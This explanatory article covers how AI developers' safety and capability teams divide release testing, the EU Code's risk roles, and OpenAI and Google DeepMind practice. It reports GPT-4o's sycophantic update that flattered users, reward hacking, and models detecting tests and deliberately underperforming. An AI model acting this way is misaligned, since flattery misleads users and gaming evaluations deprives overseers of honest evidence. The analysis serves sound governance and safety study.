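# How safety and capability teams share release checks at AI developers

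## What the two teams do before a model is released

A release check is any test or review whose result can change whether, when or how an AI developer releases a model. At large developers, two teams share most of this work. The capability team trains the model and improves what it can do. The safety team tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and builds protections against both. A security team guards the company's systems, including the machines used to train and test models, and a product team turns the model into a service for customers.

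The capability team knows the model best. Its members chose the training data, tracked the model's scores and know which settings make it perform well. They have also spent months on the model and want it released. Safety testers who never talk to them will probably underestimate the model, but testers who depend on them too heavily may find it hard to report a result that delays the launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes its members' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) and reports that most developers keep the testers in a separate team for this reason. It also considers it good practice for testers to work closely with the staff who do post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

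### From training to release

Checks start while the model is still training. Research and assessment staff first decide which planned runs need attention. According to the Forum, they consider the amount of computation, changes of architecture and whether the company plans to launch the result as a major model. During the run, the capability team saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one point in its training, and the safety team runs quick automated tests on some of them. An unexpected jump in test results is a reason to investigate further, and sometimes to tighten access before the company's own staff begin to use the model (internal deployment). The security team tracks every stored copy and limits who can reach it. The other teams need to know from the product team which tools the model will have and when the launch is due.

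The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook for makers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they have justified beforehand, such as an amount of training compute or a widening of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the English text.

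Near the end of training, the capability team hands over a candidate for release, and the main tests for dangerous capabilities begin. The safety team checks whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will require stronger protections. The method that takes the least work is to compare the new model with one the company has already cleared. If the new model scores lower, testers can often stop there, after a few days of mostly automated work. Otherwise they may test for a specific skill that experts regard as the missing step to serious harm, such as laboratory technique for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Frontier Model Forum members reported in April 2025 that such tests took from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers received the model. The most realistic method is to have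 people work through a safe imitation of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference, but this is too expensive to do for every model. For tests of hacking ability, the security team supplies a sandbox, a sealed environment in which the model can attack practice targets without reaching real ones.

Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do, rather than what it could do if asked. The safety team sets up situations in which the model might lie, exceed its permissions or hide a mistake, and examines what it does. The capability team can help most by explaining what training rewarded. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks and earns a reward for success, and a badly designed reward can teach it to cheat. The security team can add logs of the model's behaviour on company systems, and the product team can say what permissions a customer's copy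 will have. A clean result is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised the test. The Code addresses this problem by including in its definition of deception a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

In red teaming, people (and increasingly automated systems) act as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing the whole system as well as the bare model, because filters and other protections change how the product behaves. It also recommends testing both ordinary and hostile use, and trying many wordings of each request, since a small change in phrasing can change the result a lot. The product team therefore needs to give red teamers something close to the finished product, and the security team needs to give them accounts and an environment in which a successful attack does no damage.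 When an attack succeeds, the safety team works out why, and the capability team may have to retrain the model.

All four groups build safeguards against harm from the model. The capability team trains the model to refuse certain requests, usually on examples that the safety team has written. The safety team builds classifiers, smaller programs that watch for misuse. The product team can restrict access to vetted customers or cap the rate of use. The security team guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Testers need to measure the model's full ability before the safeguards hide it, then test again with the safeguards on. Refusal training also produces a new checkpoint, or version of the model, so after a fix for one finding, earlier test results may no longer hold.

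The safety team then writes up the evidence. Developers publish a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, and signatories of the Code must also send the EU's AI Office a longer Model Report. They must explain in the report why they consider the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and describe the access and resources their own testers received. The safety team gets the account of the model's training from the capability team, the list of versions for sale from the product team, and the description of security protections from the security team.

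Some developers aim to present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the idea in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name but dropped much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that passing a test at the end is one step among many. Most proposed safety cases for AI start with the finished model, in which the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. The criticism has force. A safety case that covered the whole life of a model would have to start with the capability team recording why it removed certain data or chose a certain training method. But nobody can yet reliably predict a model's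 abilities from its early checkpoints, so a safety case for AI has to rely more on late testing than one in aviation does.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Signatories of the Code may proceed only if they have judged the risks acceptable. The Forum says that the people who decide have the authority to refuse and are often separate from the testers, which partly protects the testers from project pressure. Companies also add their own checks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for leadership, and at Google DeepMind, people outside the development team run "assurance evaluations" for its governance review. At this point, the product team should propose alternatives to a full launch, such as a limited preview, and the capability team should be ready to explain what another round of training could fix.

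Developers' published safety policies often mention these arrangements without committing the company to much. For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the policies that 12 developers had published by December 2025. All 12 had some provision for accountability, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 such policies on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The results differ because METR checked whether a policy covered a topic, while Stelling and colleagues checked how much the company had committed itself to. Neither study measured what companies do in practice, which may be more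 or less than they write down.

After release, the product team sees how people use the model, the security team watches for break-ins and theft, and the safety team looks for misuse and failures that the tests missed. The capability team prepares fixes. Signatories of the Code must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if it was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If they deliberately change a model already on sale, they must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

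### Elicitation and shared test software

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during testing, because its first attempt may understate what it can do. A model may fail a hacking task with one try and no tools, then solve it with a terminal, a better prompt and more time to reason. Testers vary all these conditions and may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on similar tasks.

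Refusals often make tests understate what a model can do. Suppose a model receives 100 hacking tasks, refuses 60 and solves 20 of the 40 it attempts. Its raw score is 20%, but it solved half of the tasks it tried. If the refused tasks were no harder than the others, an attacker who gets round the refusals can expect a success rate nearer 50%. The capability team therefore makes a "low-refusal" or "helpful-only" version for the testers, with most of the safety training left out. European Commission drafters wrote into the Code access to such a version, past test results, relevant training data and the model's written reasoning. Signatories must also test with as much effort as the attackers they are worried about, and with the tools that customers are likely to have.

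A safety team could try to elicit a model's full capabilities alone, but it would be slower and would probably do it worse. The capability team already knows that the model works better with one format for tool calls than another, or that it gives up on long tasks unless the prompt tells it to keep notes. Such details can move a score across a threshold. They also let the capability team influence the result without falsifying anything, for example by spending a month tuning the model for the public benchmarks and an afternoon tuning it for the bioweapons test. One sensible check is to compare the two efforts and ask for the better settings wherever they differ. Only seven of the 12 policies in METR's count had any commitment on elicitation.

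Shared test software makes such a comparison easier. A typical program loads a named checkpoint, gives it tasks and tools inside a sandbox, scores the answers, and stores the full transcripts and settings. If both teams use it, a change in the score is more likely to come from the model than from differences in how the teams ran the test. The safety team can rerun an old test on a new checkpoint with little preparation, and the capability team can reproduce a worrying result itself rather than dispute it. By 2025, some developers had begun to build dashboards where both teams could watch key scores during training.

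Sharing a test program carries two risks. First, a bug in the program misleads everyone who uses it, so someone has to read transcripts and look for tasks that failed because of technical faults, such as a broken tool. Signatories to the Code agree to give testers engineering support for finding these faults. Second, if the capability team can see the questions, the questions may end up in the training data, and a high score would then prove little. It is therefore sensible to share the program but keep some questions private. Developers do this, and they also plant canary strings, unique pieces of text that let them search the training data for leaked test files.

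### Responsibility under the EU Code

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it that month as a voluntary tool, and developers may prove compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission would start enforcing them a year later. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

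Commitment 8 of the Code deals with responsibility for "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. It divides the responsibility into four roles:

- Oversight is the job of overseeing how the company assesses and reduces these risks. It belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership is the job of managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives who run the activities from which the risks arise, for example the head of research or the head of product, and they pass parts of it down to their managers.
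- Support and monitoring covers help with the risk process and scrutiny of it, including the risk assessments. At least one executive must hold this role, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance is the job of telling the board, or another independent body, whether the whole process is adequate. A head of internal audit might do this, with outside auditors where appropriate.

A company can assign the four roles differently, but if it follows this pattern, the AI Office will presume it has met the requirement. Smaller companies get a simpler version. The pattern resembles the "three lines of defence" that banks and other firms use, in which managers are responsible for a risk, separate staff challenge them, and auditors check both.

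In these terms, the capability team works under the owners, and most of a safety team's testing falls under support and monitoring. The head of research is responsible for the risk of a model that he or she wants to release, presumably because a research head who could pass that responsibility to another department would have little reason to avoid creating the risk. To guard against this conflict of interest, the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may produce the risk.

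That rule applies to an executive. The drafters asked for less for the staff who run the tests, mentioning "sufficient independence" only as part of one example of a healthy risk culture. Other examples include open challenge of decisions about risk, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. A separate, more substantial measure requires the company's management to ensure that everyone with one of the four responsibilities has enough people, money, computing power and access to information. Computing power and access to information are often decisive for a safety team, because the capability team competes for the same computers and holds most of the information.

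The Code does not explicitly give any of the four roles the power to stop a release. It requires the company not to proceed while the risks are unacceptable, and to describe in its Model Report how it reached the decision. If the head of research and the chief risk officer disagree about whether the risks are acceptable, Commitment 8 does not specify whose view prevails.

### A late checkpoint: an invented example

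The following case is invented but ordinary. A developer plans ten working days of tests on checkpoint A, then five days for the report and the decision, with release at the end of day 15. On the morning of day 8, the capability team delivers checkpoint B, which has had more reinforcement learning on programming tasks and no longer has a fault that made A abandon long jobs. The product team wants to release B.

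Starting again would take from day 8 to day 17, and the report and decision would take another five days, moving the release to day 22. The safety team goes through its tests one at a time to look for a shorter option.

| Test and planned length | State on A after day 7 | What A's result still proves | Work on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks, 1 day | Finished | A baseline for comparison | Rerun everything on day 8 |
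| Long hacking tasks on the low-refusal version, 5 days | Finished | B can probably do what A did; A's failures prove almost nothing | Rerun everything |
| Biology sessions with outside experts, 10 days | 7 days done | Most findings carry over, if the biology benchmarks have not moved | Spend the last 3 days on B, then repeat the most worrying sessions |
| Alignment evaluation, 4 days | Finished | Bad behaviour is a lead to follow up; good behaviour does not carry over | Rerun everything |
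| Attacks on the full product, 5 days | 2 days done | Holes in the separate misuse classifier are still there | Start again |

In the third column, evidence that A could do something dangerous is still useful on day 8, but evidence that A could not do something has lost most of its value. This is because further training seldom removes an ability but can add one, especially where it targets related skills. B's extra practice was in programming and its repaired fault affected long tasks, so the hacking results are the least suitable for the team to reuse.

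The longest rerun takes five days and ends on day 12, which leaves three days for the report and the decision. This schedule depends on the capability team delivering a low-refusal version of B on day 8. If it arrives on day 10, the hacking tests run until day 14 and the reviewers have one day to read the results. The schedule also depends on the biology benchmarks staying flat, because if they rise, the expert sessions begin again and the teams cannot finish by day 15.

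The capability team might answer that B is nearly the same model as A, and that a few automated scores could confirm it. Some developers were working on this method in 2025, but the Frontier Model Forum judged it "not yet reliable". Under the Code, signatories need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate", which supports reusing some of the biology sessions. The Code also allows a lighter process for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", but a newly developed reference model must have been through the whole process, and the AI Office must have its report. On day 8, A meets neither condition. The original plan was short in any case. The Code's drafters considered at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations, though their figure includes designing and debugging the tests as well as running them.

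The company has three reasonable choices. It can release A on day 15, if someone keeps running the tests on A until day 10. It can release B on day 22, after a full set of tests. Or it can offer B to a small group of customers on day 15, after the shorter list of tests, and finish the rest before a wider launch. The last option suits risks that grow with the number of users, but is much less suitable for a model that might act dangerously on its own.

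The capability team should give the safety team a complete list of what changed between A and B, but it should not judge whether the changes matter. The safety team should name the tests it needs to repeat and, if it has to skip any, state in writing what it cannot vouch for. An executive with the authority to move the launch date should then choose among the three options and personally sign for the remaining risk. The company also needs a rule, written before day 8, for whose decision stands if the monitoring executive objects.

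## OpenAI's releases of 2024 and 2025: short testing time and an overruled warning

OpenAI's testers had about a week to test GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with the ten working days planned by the developer in the invented example. GPT-4o, which went on to power ChatGPT for more than a year, was the company's first big launch under its preparedness policy. The policy requires tests of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. That July, The Washington Post reported, citing three people who spoke anonymously, that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The Post also reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

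A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, also spoke to the Post anonymously and gave a more favourable account. He said he had realised in April that time would be tight. He had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. The team rehearsed for a few weeks so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to read the results. The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on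 our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

One source told Kahn, Goldman and Hays that testing took nine days and that people worked more than 20 hours a day (*Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Fortune, October 2024). The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not move. According to the sources, OpenAI wanted to launch on 13 May because Google's developer conference began the next day. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

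The accounts roughly agree on the length of testing, a week or nine days, but they conflict on the more important question of whether the team finished. The preparedness representative said it did. The source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues said that by launch day the team had not fully concluded or verified its tests and had only a preliminary judgement that the model was safe.

The fallback plan was a good idea because OpenAI could report a bad result without having to cancel its event. But it only helped with results that arrived before the 13 May launch. After the launch, according to the same source, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium" and had said it would not release a model rated "high". The company replied that a flaw in the later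 tests had produced the higher ratings. That may be right, but OpenAI still had to resolve the question while the public was using the model. A longer test period would have given the team time to find errors in its tests as well as dangers in the model.

Kahn and colleagues described a similar dispute over OpenAI's next big model, o1, which came out on 12 September 2024. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and some staff thought it was not safe enough. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to release it almost as soon as training ended, and the company overruled the objections. The post-training team, which normally finishes its work before launch, was still refining the model weeks afterward. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said that OpenAI had tested o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

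### Testing times from GPT-4 to o3

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), mentions eight sources and says the cut affected staff and outside groups. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They had days to test o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release.

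These figures do not show that testing became 30 times worse. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests, and a computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks by hand. The testers also had two more years of practice by 2025. But Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats a more telling detail from the Financial Times. Someone who knew the GPT-4 tests said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation would probably find some of these sooner, but it helps least with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

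OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for dangerous tasks, to learn what a determined attacker could do with them. This takes special datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for newer models. According to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping the commitment.

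A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier checkpoint and released a later one. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. As in the invented example, the strength of that answer depends on the evidence that the later training changed little. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said of testing time that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said that no standard required fine-tuning and that the company followed best practice and published its methods.

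In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were still complaining about short testing time, saying they got days with new models where they had once had weeks. Outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they may not be able to work for all of each day. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said both problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily and testers have to "stay on their good side".

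### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is much more useful because it describes the release checks and admits that some testers had felt uneasy before the launch.

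OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff tried many small training changes separately, then combined the successful ones into a single model and tested it. Much of this training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored each answer. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each counts.

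For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and the thumbs signal for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4. If the main signal started at 100% and two changes each cut its share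 by 20 percentage points, each change would pass when tested alone, but a model trained with both would learn to flatter.

OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model, which ran on fixed sets of questions without live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

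The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that OpenAI tested several versions this way. Users preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

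OpenAI should have given this result less weight. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up, so a high approval score showed that the training had worked, but not whether users were approving of good advice or of flattery. The offline tests were separate from user approval, but none of them measured sycophancy.

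The remaining check was what OpenAI staff called a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk to the new model at length and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the testers used the word among themselves but not in their formal feedback. If the employees are right, though, the company had a fairly precise warning that it could have turned into a test within days.

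OpenAI launched the update anyway. By its own account, it had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it went ahead because the trial users liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The account does not name the person who made it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by then the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for his product team. The Model Behavior team, which raised the warning, also helped develop the chatbot. It had spent years shaping the chatbot's voice, so its members knew what a normal change felt like.

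The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI's staff reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

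The previous version, from late March, had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman had just complained in public that "the last couple of" updates, which included this one, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. By November 2025, the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of them. The cases suggest that a fallback version needs the same tests as the model it replaces, including tests for the fault that caused the rollback.

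### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said that it would formally approve the model's behaviour before every launch. It would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give expert testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, work on the sycophancy tests had already begun, and some outside experts were astonished that OpenAI did not have them, since its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

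OpenAI had also treated the update as minor and had not planned to draw attention to it. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to list their known limitations. A company is likely to test less before an update it considers small, but this one reached every ChatGPT user who had GPT-4o as the default.

The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence was the most important change, but the May 2025 account did not specify how many testers had to object, how serious their objection had to be, or who could overrule them. A manager with a good A/B result and a launch date could still decide that an objection was too vague. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5%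 before the end of the year.

### A rule for each failure

In May 2024, the testers did not have enough time. In April 2025, they gave a warning, but nobody had agreed beforehand how much weight it should have against the quantitative results. These failures need different remedies. Another week of the same tests might have changed nothing in 2025, because there would still have been no test for sycophancy and the A/B users would still have liked the model. A right to veto the launch would have been of limited use in 2024, because the team had not yet seen the result it might have objected to.

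The obvious remedy for short testing time is a minimum test period that starts when the safety team receives the final model. If the model arrives four days late, the launch moves back by four days. The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* lists a post by Adler about a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI, and the EU Code's 20 business days could serve as a starting point. The drawback is that a rival may launch first. OpenAI could have reduced that risk in 2024 by demonstrating GPT-4o on 13 May and releasing it two weeks later.

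A rule for qualitative warnings is harder to write. One workable version would have four parts:

1. Expert testers record their concerns, with example conversations, before they see the A/B results.
2. If two of them independently report the same kind of problem, the launch stops for three working days.
3. In that time, the safety team writes a small test for the suspected problem and runs it on the old and new models.
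4. If the new model does worse, it does not launch until the capability team has fixed it. If the test finds nothing, only an executive outside the product team can extend the delay.

The A/B result should not be enough to lift the hold when the suspected problem is that users like something bad for them. Under this rule, the remark that HH felt off would have led someone to ask what was off about it. A few dozen prompts about bad business plans, unwise decisions and angry messages would probably have revealed the flattery, since ordinary users noticed it quickly. This is easier to say in hindsight, and the rule would have failed if the testers had described the problem only as a change in style and nobody had thought to test for flattery.

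The main objection is that testers would stop too many good launches. Every personality update changes the model's tone, and people who have spent months with the old tone may dislike any new one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it was less validating than GPT-4o and that experts considered it safer, but that some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. A tester who shared those users' taste could have objected to the model even though it was an improvement.

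How much an objection should count depends on how often the testers object to good updates. Suppose one update in five has a serious fault, and the testers object to nine in ten of the faulty updates. If they also object to six in ten of the good updates, an update they object to has a 27% chance of having a serious fault. If they object to only one in ten of the good updates, the chance is 69%. OpenAI's accounts do not give the testers' record on earlier updates, so nobody outside the company can say which figure is closer. A developer that wants to use testers' objections as evidence should keep that record.

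Even 27% is enough to justify a short delay. With five major updates a year, the testers who object more readily would raise two or three false alarms, each delaying a release by three working days, for a total of six to nine days a year. That is a minor harm compared with sending a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people. But 27% is much too low to justify cancelling a launch, so the rule should give testers an automatic right to a delay and base the final decision on the test that follows. The more serious problem with false alarms is that managers learn to ignore them. If the three-day tests kept finding nothing, the company would have good reason to raise the number of testers who must agree, but it should do that between launches, when no model is waiting for release.

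## Google DeepMind's separate testing group

At Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, a group outside the model's development team runs some of the safety tests before release, using questions that the developers have not seen. This separation is meant to prevent a model from being judged by the same measure used to train it. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it trained GPT-4o to earn users' approval and then relied on users' approval to judge it.

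*Gemini* (2023), Google's first technical report on the models, described in December 2023 how a group outside the development team runs tests called assurance evaluations. The group usually runs them at the end of a training run or at another important milestone, with a standard set of tests for each type of content, such as text or images. The data are "strictly held out", so the developers cannot train on them. The developers receive only high-level findings to help them fix problems.

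*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes assurance evaluations from the developers' own "development evaluations". Developers run the latter regularly during training to measure how well each checkpoint follows a safety policy and decide what to improve. Assurance evaluations inform the decision about public release and cover the most critical safety categories. Besides the risk of questions leaking into the training data, the paper gives another reason for keeping assurance evaluations from the developers, which is that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it their target (Goodhart's law). For example, a team that can see the 30 medical questions its model fails may teach it those 30 answers without improving its answers to other medical questions. Banks similarly require financial models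 to be validated by staff who did not build them.

### Whether the arrangement still holds

Google described almost the same arrangement in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the models two generations later. The tests were still separate from the development team, and the prompts stayed secret "to prevent overfitting", which happens when a model learns a particular test rather than the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

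The evidence is less direct for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the company developed Gemini 3 "in close partnership with internal safety and security teams", with red teaming and safety reviews. One of Google's specialist groups, the Content Adversarial Red Team, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes Argon's 14-page model card (Google's name for a system card) and 217-page safety report. According to this summary, Google used training and deployment evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews, and the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds".

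Google still tests its models against a pass mark before release. It probably still keeps some of those tests from the developers, but thezvi's summary does not mention an outside group or secret prompts. Gemini 2.5 is the last model for which there is firm evidence of those two features.

Google DeepMind's cards for smaller models are little help in learning how Google tested them. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model from July 2026, a reader must go from the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, and then to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. Both of the newer cards list safety results from the development phase, the kind that assurance evaluations are supposed to check.

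Google also tests for catastrophic risks under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The main weakness in the Gemini 3 tests was that Google did not run all of them on the final version of the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on "a similar earlier version". Outside testers, who chose their own methods, also used an earlier version. Google then compared the earlier and final versions on general capability tests, found no material change, and ran a limited number of extra tests on the final one.

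Google's comparison has the same weakness as the capability team's proposed comparison of checkpoints A and B in the invented example, though its extra tests make the case stronger than benchmark scores alone would. Secret questions and independent testers do not help much if the testers have the wrong version of the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April 2026, requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release, though low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. A later version gets another full assessment only if Google finds a meaningful gain in capability and believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The framework does not specify which team makes that judgement. Google will have to make it often, because it now releases models quickly. When Neon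 replaced Argon in November 2026, it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

Hiding a question from the developers does not stop a model from noticing that it looks like a test. thezvi reported that Argon was much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it was being tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem and on deliberate underperformance in its biological and chemical assessment, as well as sections on outside testing for each kind of misuse. Outside testing needs supervision too. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions that Gemini models broke into three companies during a contractor's test.

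### Who reviews the results and who approves a release

The testers do not decide whether to release the model. For Gemini 2.5, they reported their results to the Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, this council is chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Google DeepMind (2025) described the AGI council's role as making recommendations.

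Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn about the assurance evaluations so that its members could interpret the results later. This is good practice because reviewers who have already discussed what a bad score would mean will find it harder to explain one away a week before launch.

A different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report*. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council advises on long-term questions. The passage about the Launch Review forum does not list its members or explain what happens if the Responsibility and Safety Council disagrees with the forum.

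The Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer about who decides. If a model has reached a threshold for misuse, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance states that Google has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities, but does not name the people or councils that hold them. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in many developers' policies.

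Who makes the decision matters because test results often leave room for judgement. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in one set and none of the 13 in a newer set. These results reached Google's alert threshold, an early warning, but the company decided the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level itself.

An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, but did not reach the alert threshold, because Google had revised its framework in the meantime. Google kept the protections in place and said the new version of the framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but separating testers from developers does not settle where the threshold should be.

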